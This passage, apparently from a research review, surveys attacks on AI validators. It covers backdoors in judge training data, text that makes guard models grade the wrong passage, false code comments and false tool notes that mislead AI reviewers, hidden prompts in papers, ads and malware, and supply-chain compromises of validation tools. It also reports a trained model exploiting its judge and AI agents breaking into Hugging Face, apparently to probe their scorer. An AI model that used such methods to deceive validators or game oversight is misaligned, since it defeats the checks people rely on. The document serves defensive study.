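Unit 42 also writes that retraining a judge on such strings can reduce the success rate from about 99% to near zero. The paper supports this for strings like those used in the retraining, where Omni-Judge's rate fell from 99.1% to 0% and Qwen3-30B's from 99.4% to 3.7%. Li and colleagues then tested the retrained judges on strings that the judges had never seen, found on unrelated families of models. Qwen3-30B's rate fell from 98.3% to 0.4%, but Omni-Judge's rose slightly, from 30.4% to 32.3%. The researchers reduced Omni-Judge's rate to 10.0% by sorting the training strings into nine types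 and giving each type equal weight. The rate was 12.3% against 3,954 strings that they discovered later.

Retraining on more examples sometimes made the judge easier to mislead. After Omni-Judge was retrained on ten strings of varied types, unseen strings misled it at a rate of 4.0%. With fifty strings, most of them from two types, the rate was 99.9%, compared with 30.4% before any retraining. Li and colleagues trained only one model for each number of strings, so chance may explain part of this difference. Still, a vendor's claim that attacks almost never succeed after retraining means little unless the test strings differed in type from the training strings.

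In the final experiment, which had no human attacker, the researchers trained a small language model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever Qwen3-30B accepted its answer. In five of ten runs, Qwen3-30B wrongly accepted at least 200 outputs, and the average over all ten was 655 out of 8,000. Most of the wrongly accepted outputs contained no solution. With a retrained judge, no run reached 200 and the average fell to 42. A company that trains an AI system on a validator's verdicts may therefore unintentionally teach the system to exploit the validator.

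### Tampering during a judge's training

In all the tests above, the attacker could not change the judge itself. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors by altering a judge's training data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to score answers from 1 to 5 and to give high scores when a trigger appeared. They trained a second model to include the trigger in every answer, as a dishonest competitor in a ranking might.

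The damage depended on how much of the data the attacker controlled. The weakest attacker posts text on websites that a developer may later collect, but cannot choose the scores that the text receives or which pages the developer uses. This attacker raised the second model's scores by 20%. Every score in that training data was still correct, so a check for wrong scores would have found nothing. A dishonest annotator, who also chooses the scores, has more control. The strongest attacker, who controls the whole training set or publishes an altered model for others to download, raised the average score from 1.5 to 4.9 out of 5.

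Altering only 1% of the training data, about 1,000 of the 100,000 examples in these experiments, let the attacker triple the second model's score. For a judge that compares two answers, altering the same share was enough to make the attacker's model win 76.4% of comparisons.

Tong and colleagues also altered 10% of the training data for a judge that detects toxic prompts, as a guard model does. They report in their abstract that the judge then labelled toxic prompts as non-toxic 89% of the time, but they give the figure as 82.9% in their introduction. Their success rates for judges that score answers also call for some caution, because they measure how often a judge gives the top score, and a good answer can earn that score without any backdoor.

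In *BadJudge*, averaging the parameters of two judges removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect without reducing accuracy. *BadJudge* did not test backdoors designed to survive such a repair, however, and Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can build a model that resists one common repair, further training. Averaging also requires access to the parameters, which users of a hosted validator do not have.

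### Guard models

In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026), an independent researcher, tested five guard models, including smaller versions of two that Eiras and colleagues had used. The attack leaves a harmful request unchanged but adds text that makes the guard grade a harmless passage instead, so the request gets through. Kanwat used 600 harmful and 600 harmless items for each guard except the largest, which was tested on 200 of each.

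| Guard model | Wrong acceptance, no attack | Wrong rejection, no attack | Success of an attack chosen before the test | Success of the best of 52 attack types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 10.7% | 27.8% | 81.7% | 93.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 37.7% | 15.8% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 43.5% | 12.0% | 71.7% | 100% |
| Shieldstral 3B | 50.0% | 6.7% | 71.7% | 99.2% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 72.0% | 2.8% | 73.6% | 100% |

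The two attack columns count only harmful items that the guard rejected when nobody attacked it. The overall wrong-acceptance rate also includes the items it missed without an attack. ShieldGemma misses 72% of harmful items without an attack, and the attack chosen beforehand succeeds on 73.6% of the other 28%, so about 93% of all harmful items would pass. The same calculation gives about 84% for Qwen3Guard.

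Kanwat picked the best of the 52 types after seeing the results, which favours the attacker. But anyone can download these guards and make the same comparison before attacking a company that uses one, so the last column may be closer to what a careful attacker would achieve against a public guard model.

Text that merely told the guard what to do had little effect, getting past four of the guards at most 7% of the time and past ShieldGemma 20% of the time. In a smaller experiment on Shieldstral, Kanwat made the substituted passage harmful as well, and the guard then rejected all 39 items. Both results suggest that the guard was applying its usual test to the wrong text. If so, telling it to ignore commands in the material would not help, and doing so did not stop the attack on Shieldstral. This explanation fits Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard best. Some of the successful attacks on the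 other guards were due to different weaknesses.

Kanwat retrained Shieldstral, which reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6% on variants not included in the training. An automated search with access to the guard's scores then got past the retrained version on 47 of 50 items. On 26 of those 47, harmless text that did not imitate the guard's prompt was also enough, so the retraining had not fixed other weaknesses.

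*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) likewise found that a guard's result against one attack did not carry over to another. Under the first of two automated attacks, the guard model let through 3% of the attacked prompts, so a company that had run only that test would have thought its guard was nearly secure. But 55 kinds of harmful request got past the guard only under the second attack, compared with 6 that did so only under the first.

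### A disagreement over AI code reviewers

Programs usually contain comments, which are notes for human readers that have no effect when the program runs. Researchers disagree about whether false comments can mislead an AI code reviewer.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *ALIBI*, found that a coding agent can mislead AI reviewers with false comments in its code. The agent writes code with a real flaw, adds comments that falsely describe it as safe, and revises them using the reviewer's explanations. They tested four systems designed to find vulnerabilities on 125 cases of one common flaw, in which a program tries to use a memory address that may be empty. The attack reversed 103 of the most resistant system's 113 correct verdicts, and 112 of 115, 106 of 111 and 105 of 105 for the others.

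Thornton (2026) found the opposite. According to a one-sentence summary in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026), comments claiming that the code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) adds that these were frontier models and that the benchmark had 100 samples.

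A third result also points to more resistant reviewers. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared its own attack with ALIBI and other text-based attacks on two recent models. Its attack succeeded 2.5 times as often as the best text-based attack against Sonnet 5 and 12.5 times as often against GPT-5.5. Since no success rate can exceed 100%, the best text-based attack succeeded at most 40% of the time against Sonnet 5 and at most 8% against GPT-5.5.

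| | ALIBI | Gong and colleagues, text-based attacks | Thornton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o | Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 | Eight frontier models |
| Material | One type of flaw in C and C++ functions | 84 types of flaw in pull requests, eight languages | Code with planted comments |
| Cases | 125 | 159 | 100 |
| Attempts | Up to 60 verdicts per case | Five rounds of review | Not given in either summary |
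| Result | 91% to 100% | At most 40% and 8% | No significant effect |

The models are the most obvious difference. Two of ALIBI's four systems use small models, and the other two use GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are much older than Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. But model strength cannot be the whole explanation, because the system built on GPT-4o did worse than the one built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the GPT-4o system, several agents debate each suspected flaw, and one of them defends the code. In 30% of the successful attacks, the agent looking for flaws objected to the code, but the defending agent used the false comment to win the argument.

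The tasks also differ in how much the reviewer can check. ALIBI's comments typically claim that some other part of the program prevents the problem, and the detector cannot verify this from the code it is given. The reviewers in the pull-request study could run code before deciding, which gives a reviewer a better chance of exposing a false claim about how the program behaves.

The number of attempts may matter as much as either. ALIBI starts with ten comments in different styles and can revise each one up to five times, so it can get up to 60 verdicts per case, and it needs only one approval. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, 60 attempts would succeed 91% of the time and five attempts only 18%. The real attempts were more effective, with a single comment reversing 15% to 37% of verdicts on the first try, depending on its style. After about 30 verdicts, the attack had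 succeeded in about 90% or more of cases for every system.

Thornton's result does not establish that comments have no effect, because a benchmark of 100 samples can miss a small change and an average can hide changes in opposite directions. Liu and Gao cite another study, by Alexopoulos and colleagues, in which blunt attempts to influence a reviewer sometimes backfired by raising suspicion. In the same study, an attacker hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from review pipelines in production use by repeatedly refining the pull-request descriptions.

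These findings are compatible if a fixed comment seldom changes a strong model's verdict but an attacker who can keep revising often succeeds. The evidence for this is incomplete because the studies differed in model, task and number of attempts. Giving an attacker ALIBI's 60 attempts against a recent reviewer would show how much of the difference comes from the models.

### False assurances from other tools

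Many AI code reviewers also read the output of static analysers, programs that look for flaws in code without running it. These tools make mistakes even when nobody has tampered with them. Liu and Gao measured how a wrong note from such a tool affects a language model.

Liu and Gao took 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pair containing a vulnerable version and its repaired version. Eleven model configurations from four vendors judged functions from these pairs with different notes attached, giving 16,572 verdicts in total. Some notes were true. Others gave a false assurance that the vulnerable function contained a safety check, or a false alarm that the repaired function lacked one. Liu and Gao compared each false note with a true note about the same operations, so the difference in verdicts came from the falsehood rather than the presence of a note.

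False assurances reduced the detection of real vulnerabilities by 11 points for one model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. A model that read a false alarm tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it, whereas a model that read a false assurance often didn't look. The difference between false assurances and false alarms also appeared when Liu and Gao repeated the comparison on seven new models. True notes improved accuracy by only 2 points, with a margin of error that included zero.

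Difficulty reading code probably doesn't explain these mistakes. In a preliminary experiment with short Python programs, one of the models made 337 claims about the programs' structure, all of them correct. In early trials on C and C++ functions, it sometimes reached the right judgment and then abandoned it because of a note.

An attacker who controls an analyser, or who can write text that looks like its output, would therefore do best to report that everything is fine. ALIBI's tool-style comments did this and were among its more successful styles. Liu and Gao also tried having the model check each note against the code in a separate step before giving its verdict. In a planned test on 300 new pairs, this recovered 12 points of accuracy for one model. A second model gained about half as much, which was too little to rule out chance. The models judged each function in isolation, so the study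 does not cover a reviewer that can search the rest of the program.

### From a laboratory rate to a deployed product

Most of these researchers tested models that anyone can download. A vendor's hosted reviewer may use a different model, a private prompt and further checks. The results varied so much with the prompt and the model that a customer cannot assume a hosted product is safer or less safe than the tested models.

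ALIBI's attacker could also query a local copy of the detector as often as necessary, with no rate limit or monitoring for abuse. The online shop described earlier would have a record of each rejected pull request and could block the account after a few. The shop's downloaded guard model offers less of this protection, because an attacker can practise on another copy and submit only the attack that works.

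Misleading one validator does not necessarily cause harm. Kanwat measured whether the guard accepted a request, but not how the model behind it responded. In the shop, a change that gets past the AI reviewer still faces two more checks, and no test reported here covered a full series of checks like this.

A product can make a wrong decision even when its validator answers correctly. *DICE* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that answers structured questions for other software. The study altered one component around Jev at a time: the one that extracts the facts, writes the question, or interprets the answer. In sets of about a dozen invented cases, each kind of alteration produced wrong final decisions even though Jev had answered its questions correctly, so testing Jev alone would not have found any of these failures. In one set, the product reused a genuine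 approval given before a record had changed.

The reported attack success rates often come from another AI judge. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) scored the same stored responses with two judges and measured one attack's success rate against one model as 79% with one judge and 68% with the other. The judges did agree on which of two conditions was worse for the attacker. ALIBI used a language model to confirm that each test program contained the flaw, so if the model wrongly confirmed a flaw, a correct approval would be counted as a successful attack. Gong and colleagues avoided this problem by running a working exploit against the approved code.

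Laboratory tests also don't measure how often a company will be attacked. Suppose a company reviews 12,000 changes a year and one in 10,000 is hostile. A validator that wrongly accepts 90% of hostile changes would let through about one a year, and one that accepts 8% would let through about one a decade. If one change in 100 were hostile, even the better validator would let through nearly ten a year.

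## Manipulation attempts recorded in real use

People try to manipulate AI validators outside the laboratory. Researchers and security companies have found text addressed to AI reviewers in research papers, a scam advertisement and malicious software. None of their reports gives a wrong-acceptance rate or confirms that such text made a validator approve something it would otherwise have rejected. In most of these cases a person, not an AI system, produced the material under review, but the validator has the same weakness in either case.

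### Hidden text in research papers

Some researchers who review papers submitted to journals and conferences hand the work to a language model. In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported that authors had hidden instructions for such models in papers on arXiv, a public site where researchers post papers before review. Human readers could not see the text, but a model given the file would receive it.

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for known phrases and found 18 such papers, one more than the newspaper had. Ten contained requests for a positive review, three contained requests for a recommendation to accept the paper, and two contained both. The other three contained detailed instructions on what to write in the review. The same searches found nothing on four other preprint sites, and Google Scholar showed no published, peer-reviewed paper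 with such text. *PhantomLint* (2025), which tested a tool for detecting hidden text, found more examples through Google, including some in CVs.

Lin calls the 18 papers a lower bound, not an estimate of how common the practice is. A search for known phrases misses new wording. It also misses text that authors hid in the submitted version and removed before publishing, and outsiders cannot search a conference's confidential submissions. Many of the 18 used nearly identical wording, which suggests to Lin that authors copied it from one another.

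One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin finds this hard to believe, because a trap could have used a neutral instruction, but these instructions all favoured the author.

Nobody has shown that any of the 18 papers received a better review because of its hidden text. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) points out that Lin's count leaves this open. In a small test by Lin, hidden text did not change the output when the user had explicitly asked the model for criticism. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested hidden text from arXiv on two papers that a leading machine-learning conference had rejected. It used rejected papers because they are more likely to have faults that an honest review would mention. A model may praise a good paper anyway, so a favourable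 AI review of a paper with hidden text is weak evidence of manipulation unless someone also checks what the model would have written without that text.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) searched its submissions in July 2025 and found "a handful" of cases of hidden text among its accepted papers, according to ICML's *Publication Ethics*. The organisers had learned of the problem only after deciding which papers to accept. They let the papers stand because the conference was about a week away, but reported the authors to ICML's board. Their acceptance does not show that the hidden text helped, particularly since ICML's rules forbade reviewers to write reviews with language models. ICML still classed the practice as misconduct, and compared it to offering a bribe to a reviewer who is not supposed to take one.

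The rules have since become stricter. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* makes prompt injection a ground for rejecting all of an author's submissions, whether or not the co-authors knew about it. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) also treats hidden instructions as misconduct in its 2026 policy, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026).

No better count has been published since. In its retrospective, ICLR (2026) reports 19,525 submissions and 779 rejections for breaches of procedure or content rules. Some of those rejections were for invented references, and ICLR gives no count of any that involved hidden instructions. In September 2026, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a review of the subject, still relied on the 18 papers from July 2025 as its evidence of real attempts.

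### Hidden text planted by organisers

The best evidence that hidden text can affect real reviews comes from conference organisers who planted it themselves. ICML assigned some of its 2026 reviewers, with their agreement, to a policy that banned language models. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that, to enforce the ban, the organisers added hidden text to every submitted paper instructing a model to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, so a person was extremely unlikely to use the right pair by chance.

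They caught 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use a model. A person checked each one, and the organisers put the probability of even one false accusation at 0.0001. So in hundreds of real reviews, a model followed an instruction in the material under review, and the reviewer submitted the result. But the same models might have ignored an instruction to recommend acceptance, which is a bigger request than adding a harmless phrase.

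The 795 reviews are about 1% of all reviews at the conference. That total includes reviews by people whom ICML allowed to use models for some purposes, so the share among reviewers under the ban must have been higher. The method also misses cases because models don't always follow the instruction. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed it more than 80% of the time. At a rate of 80%, the 795 detections would imply about 990 reviews in which someone had given a model the marked paper. Reviewers who noticed the instruction or rewrote the model's text would add to that number.

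NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, also planted hidden instructions in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a computer scientist reviewing for the conference, saw the hidden text when he converted a paper to another file format. He blamed the authors and at first rejected the paper, but withdrew his objection after finding hidden text in a second one. Anyone counting hidden instructions in review copies now has to separate those planted by organisers from those planted by authors.

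### Advertisements and web pages

In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a scam page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments. According to Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, the page contained 24 attempts to manipulate an AI system that checks advertisements into approving it. To Unit 42's knowledge, no one had previously reported a real attempt of this kind.

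Unit 42 calls the case a "bypass" in one of the report's headings, but says in the text that it knows of no confirmed success against an ad checker in use. It rates the attempt as high severity, though its ratings reflect what the attacker wanted rather than what happened. It also gives no outcome for another example, a personal website with text aimed at AI systems that screen job applicants. Unit 42's parent company sells products that detect such pages, so Unit 42 has an interest in making the threat sound serious. That makes its admission that it knows of no confirmed success more credible.

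Other researchers have searched the web more systematically. Google searched a collection of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month, excluding social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) processed part of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and checked the suspicious pages to remove false alarms.

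Searches like these could estimate what share of web pages contain prompt injections, but they don't show how many of those pages a validator read or what verdict it gave. Many of the injections aren't aimed at validators. Unit 42's examples include text meant to make an AI agent buy running shoes or repeat one word millions of times.

### Software packages and malware

Security companies use language models to examine suspicious programs, and a few malware authors have begun to include text aimed at those models. In June 2025, Check Point Research's *In the Wild* described a malicious program named Skynet that someone had uploaded anonymously to VirusTotal, a site that scans files. The program contained text telling an AI analyser to report that it had found no malware. Check Point's *AI Evasion* calls this the first documented case of its kind. The program seemed unfinished, and the researchers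 could only guess why its author had included the text.

In a second case, the security company Koi found a package on npm, a public registry from which programmers download JavaScript code. The package imitated a popular code-checking tool and, when installed, sent the passwords and access keys stored in the programmer's environment to the attacker. It also contained a line of text that the program never used, meant to make AI scanners judge the package safe. Koi says it doesn't know whether the line misled any security tool.

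The package had 18,988 downloads and was still available in December 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). Koi reports that an open-source security project had identified an earlier version as malicious in February 2024, but the registry did not remove the package, and vulnerability databases listed the earlier version without flagging the later ones. The package could have spread this way even if no AI scanner had ever read it, so the downloads do not show that the line worked.

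Reports from 2026 describe more attempts but no confirmed false verdict on a package. *The Package Was Not Hiding Malware. It Was Training the Reviewer* (Wes, 2026), a security newsletter, relays several of these reports second-hand. According to the newsletter, Microsoft saw prompt-injection attempts against AI systems that work on code repositories, and Amazon judged that packages may increasingly contain text aimed at AI code reviewers. Wes writes that no one knows how often such text has changed a real verdict.

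The newsletter also describes an attack, reported by the security company Snyk, that did cause damage. An attacker's text reached an AI agent that could run commands, which contributed to an unauthorised release of Cline, an AI coding tool. Anyone who checks the registry can see an unauthorised release, whereas a validator's mistaken approval looks like any other approval in the record.

AI systems may also come to probe their validators without a human attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the scorer in the agents' evaluation worked.

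### Recorded refusals

Text of this kind has failed against some AI systems. Check Point Research gave the Skynet program to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and neither followed the instruction. The company's own AI analysis system labelled the file malicious and flagged the attempted manipulation, according to Computing's *New malware discovered that tries to manipulate AI into declaring it harmless*. Koi's scanner flagged the npm package because it contained text addressed to scanners.

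These refusals do not show that validators can resist a skilled attacker. Check Point's researchers thought the text in Skynet was badly written, and they tested the two models after finding it. Koi had trained its scanner to look for such text. Both companies sell security products, and a vendor has more reason to publish an attack its product caught than one it missed. In the laboratory tests, a blunt instruction was also among the easier attacks for specialised judges to resist.

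### Why the reports give no rate

Calculating a wrong-acceptance rate under attack requires knowing how many attacks the validator caught and how many it missed. Finders usually learn of some that it caught but seldom of those it missed, because a successful attacker has no reason to report the attack and the company does not know it happened. Finders also searched different things, and in several reports they did not know whether any validator had read the attempt they found.

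| Report | What it counted | Where the finder looked | Effect on a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin | 18 papers | Public preprints with known phrases | Unknown |
| ICML, 2025 | "A handful" of papers | Its own submissions | Unknown |
| Unit 42 | One scam page with 24 attempts | Its own monitoring of the web | No confirmed success |
| Check Point Research | One malicious program | A public file-scanning site | Two models resisted in a later test |
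| Koi | One package | Packages its scanner examined | Koi's scanner resisted, others unknown |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 795 reviews | Reviews by people under the ban | Added phrases, no known change of verdict |

Adding up the attempts would not give a rate either. Dividing Lin's 18 papers by the number of papers on arXiv, for example, would give a minimum for how often authors leave such text in public, but it would not show how often an AI reviewer obeys it. The absence of a confirmed success is equally hard to interpret, because it could mean that validators resisted every attack or that nobody checked their approvals.

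### What it would take to estimate one

A company would first need logs that let it reconstruct each verdict. They should contain the exact text the model received, including anything invisible to a human reader, as well as the model version, rule set, verdict and explanation. They should also include the author's earlier attempts, because an approval on the tenth try means something different from one on the first.

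With those logs, the company can test whether suspicious text changed a verdict. It removes the text from a copy of the input, then runs the same version of the validator several times on both the original and the copy, since a model's verdict can vary between runs. If the validator usually accepts the original and rejects the cleaned copy, the text probably changed the verdict. A customer of a hosted reviewer may be unable to run this test if the vendor has since changed the model.

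Reviewers cannot tell from logs alone which approvals to examine, so they have to read a random sample of the changes the validator accepted. The sample must be large when attacks are rare. Suppose the online shop's validator examines 12,000 changes in a year and rejects 600. Reviewers study the rejected changes and find six attacks. They then read 1,000 of the 11,400 accepted changes, chosen at random, and find none.

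Given that result, the wrong-acceptance rate could plausibly be anything from 0% to 84% (32 of 38 attacks). If 32 of the accepted changes were attacks, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss all of them about one time in 20. To lower the upper figure to 50%, people would have to read about 4,000 accepted changes and again find no attacks. Even then, the estimate would hold only if they recognised every attack they read, which is doubtful if an attack is a convincing false comment.

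The shop could get more from the same effort by reading a larger share of the risky changes, such as those from new contributors or those containing text addressed to a model. It would then have to weight the results, so that if people read one in ten changes from a group and find one attack, it counts as ten. Several companies could also pool their counts if they defined an attack the same way.

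Conferences are in a better position because they hold every submission. Lin proposes that they compare the text stored in each file with the text that software recognises in an image of the page, which would expose most text that a human reader cannot see. If conferences ran this check on every submission as it arrived, before authors could clean up their papers, they would learn what share contain hidden instructions. They could then have a model review each of those papers with and without the hidden text.

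The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence would be a good place to try this. Starting with its 2026 conference, every paper receives an AI review as well as human ones, so any hidden text in a submission is likely to reach a model. The AI reviews contain no scores, so the organisers would have to compare which criticisms the model made or left out.

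## Incidents and disclosed flaws in validation tools

People hide text in papers and packages to mislead a validator that is otherwise working normally. In 2026, attackers also compromised validation tools and used them to steal from the companies running them. These thefts left better evidence than the attempts at manipulation, because a malicious release is a public file that anyone can compare with the previous version.

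Only some of the affected tools are AI validators. Guardrails AI supplies software for building them, and CodeRabbit sells an AI code reviewer. Trivy and KICS are conventional scanners, which use fixed rules to look for known flaws. LiteLLM is a gateway, a program that passes requests from a company's software to many language models, and companies can attach validators to it. The scanners and the gateway are relevant because they run where a validator would, next to a company's code and passwords.

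### The Guardrails AI release

Guardrails AI is an open-source framework that programmers add to their software to check a language model's replies, for instance whether a reply has the required format and follows policy. They download it from PyPI, the public registry for Python packages.

OSV's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026) reproduces the maintainers' advisory in a public database of software flaws. According to the advisory, an attacker published a malicious version, 0.10.1, at about 6 p.m. Pacific time on 11 May 2026. Security researchers identified it within about two hours, and PyPI stopped further installations by quarantining the project. The incident has the identifier CVE-2026-45758 and a severity score of 9.6 out of 10.

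The security company Gurucul compared the malicious version with the one before it. Its *Malicious Payload Delivery Discovered in Guardrails-AI PyPI Package* reports that the attacker added about 15 lines to one file and changed nothing else. Whenever a program loaded the package on a Linux computer, the new lines downloaded a second program from an outside server and ran it. The attacker could replace that second program at any time without publishing another version of the package, so inspecting the package alone could not show what a victim's computer had run. *Malicious code in guardrails-ai (PyPI)* (2026), an OSV database entry from Google's open-source security team, reports that the malware stole credentials, used them to spread to every package it could reach, and tried to remain on the machine.

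Gurucul also relays the maintainers' longer advisory, which explains how the attacker was able to publish version 0.10.1. The attacker stole an employee's GitHub personal access token, a string that lets software act on GitHub in the employee's name, and used it to start automated workflows in several of the company's repositories. Those workflows exposed deployment secrets, which the attacker used to publish the version. No language model was involved. It is still unclear how the attacker stole the token.

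GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Guardrails-Ai package* contains one entry that repeats the maintainers' account of the attack and another that gives a different cause. The second entry dates the attack to 19 May and attributes it to a compromised maintainer account on npm, the JavaScript registry, during a wave of malicious releases of charting software. This text probably describes another attack, because Guardrails AI is a Python package that does not draw charts, and the entry's own title refers to a PyPI account.

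The official record, MITRE's *Malicious code in guardrails-ai 0.10.1 (supply chain compromise)* (2026), last updated in June, lists 0.10.1 as the only affected version. It therefore doesn't support a second compromise on 19 May, which would also explain GitLab's entry. The maintainers' account has much better support, but the conflict will stay formally unresolved until GitLab corrects or explains its entry.

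### What the maintainers could rule out

According to the advisory, the maintainers saw no requests to their own servers from version 0.10.1 and found no evidence in their logs that user data had left through their systems.

Neither finding is strong evidence about what happened on users' machines. The malware communicated with servers that the attacker controlled, so a theft from a user would leave no trace in Guardrails AI's logs. The lack of requests may mean that few people ran the malicious version, but a program can load the package without contacting the company. The advisory does not give the number of installations.

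The maintainers told anyone who had installed version 0.10.1 to treat the machine as potentially compromised and replace every credential on it. They also cancelled all users' keys for Guardrails Hub, a catalogue of ready-made validators, and for another product, Snowglobe. The cancellation took effect 44 hours after the malicious release. Including people who had never installed that release was a sensible precaution, because the attacker had reached the company's deployment secrets.

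The severity score describes what the malware could do to a machine that ran it, not how many machines ran it. In the same record, the US cybersecurity agency CISA marked exploitation as "none". That label is easy to misread because it suits accidental flaws, which an attacker must find and then exploit. In this case, the release itself was the attack.

The warnings also reached users at very different times. Google's entry appeared less than five hours after the release, and GitHub's advisory database listed the incident on 19 May. The official CVE record followed on 5 June, so a company that relied on CVE records alone would have learned of the theft 25 days after the release. A company that had pinned version 0.10.0 would never have received the malicious code.

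### The campaign behind it

The Guardrails AI release was part of a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud. Google's entry and The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) attribute it to a group called TeamPCP. The campaign spread a worm, a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. Other victims included TanStack, which makes tools for building websites, and the AI developer Mistral. According to a notice from LiteLLM, the campaign affected more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages.

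Several of the server addresses in Google's entry for Guardrails AI also appear in The Hacker News' account of the npm packages, which supports the link. The timing does too. TeamPCP published the worm's code on 12 May, according to GitLab's *Une campagne imitant Shai-Hulud cible les développeurs Python via le typosquatting PyPI* (2026), and the Guardrails AI release appeared at about 1 a.m. UTC that day, so a copycat would have had an hour at most to use the code. Unrelated attackers have since used it, so similar code is much weaker evidence of who was responsible for later attacks.

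The attackers used more than one entry point. At TanStack they published without stealing a publishing token, by getting their code to run inside the project's own release process, which then obtained a short-lived permission to publish. The malicious packages therefore carried valid provenance attestations, which are signed statements of which source and build process produced a file. A researcher at the security company StepSecurity called the worm the first documented on npm to produce malicious packages with valid attestations. A control that would have stopped the theft at Guardrails AI might therefore not have stopped the attack at TanStack.

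### Trivy, KICS and LiteLLM in March

Two months earlier, TeamPCP had attacked the makers of conventional scanners. Aqua Security's Trivy searches software for known vulnerabilities. Many companies run it automatically each time they build a program, in the same system that stores their publishing credentials.

On 19 March 2026 the attackers used an Aqua service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person, to release a malicious version of Trivy. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* reports that they also redirected 75 of the 76 version labels on the component that runs Trivy inside GitHub. Because GitHub version labels can be moved, a company that requested a specific version could still have received the attackers' code. The altered component stole secrets from the build systems that ran it.

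The attack on KICS, a Checkmarx scanner that looks for unsafe settings in configuration files, followed on 23 March. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* reports that the same group redirected all 35 KICS version labels, again through a compromised service account. How long the altered versions of Trivy and KICS stayed available is less clear than for LiteLLM.

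On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they uploaded the packages directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's release process. The malware searched for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys. A gateway like LiteLLM is an attractive target because it holds a company's keys for every model provider the company uses.

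Accounts of how long the exposure lasted differ by more than two hours. All agree that it began at 10:39 UTC. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined the packages after about 40 minutes, and HackerNoon puts the quarantine at around 11:25. An alert from NHS Digital, part of England's health service, gives 13:38, almost three hours after the upload. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* says the packages were gone from PyPI by 16:00. LiteLLM warned everyone who had installed the software before 16:00, and the period up to that time is the safer guide for users deciding whether to replace credentials.

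The attack was discovered partly by luck. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that a programmer's computer stopped responding shortly after he installed the package. A mistake in the malware made it keep starting copies of itself until the memory was full. He traced the problem to LiteLLM and published what he found. A programming mistake reportedly exposed the attack in Thompson's compiler too.

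The evidence that the Trivy attack led to the LiteLLM attack is good but incomplete. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build process to make its releases safer, and believes the compromise began there. HackerNoon reports that LiteLLM had not pinned Trivy to a fixed version, so the build system fetched the malicious version, which sent LiteLLM's PyPI publishing token to the attackers, who used it five days later.

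KICS seems to have been a parallel victim rather than a link between the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks. Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* describes both scanners as sources of stolen credentials for the later attacks, but HackerNoon traces the LiteLLM token to Trivy alone. How the attackers got into the KICS account is also uncertain. A DEV Community post claims that Aqua replaced only some of its credentials after the attack and left a way in, but the post is a weak source for a claim about another company's response.

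The scale is harder to establish. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, gives figures of over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. Xygeni puts LiteLLM's downloads at about 3.6 million a day. At that rate, LiteLLM would be downloaded about 100,000 times in 40 minutes and 450,000 times in three hours, including some downloads of older, safe versions. To reach 434,000, the exposure would have to have lasted three hours, the longest estimate, and nearly every download would have to have been malicious. The figure more likely includes pipelines that used LiteLLM but never ran the malware.

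### LiteLLM again in October

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, with isolated environments and stronger checks. On 21 October 2026 the new process released malware anyway.

The cause was a key that LiteLLM had failed to cancel. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), on 27 May an employee accidentally published the master key for a system that ran the company's AI agents. Staff quickly noticed, removed the key from view and listed it for cancellation, but it still worked when an attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days after the leak.

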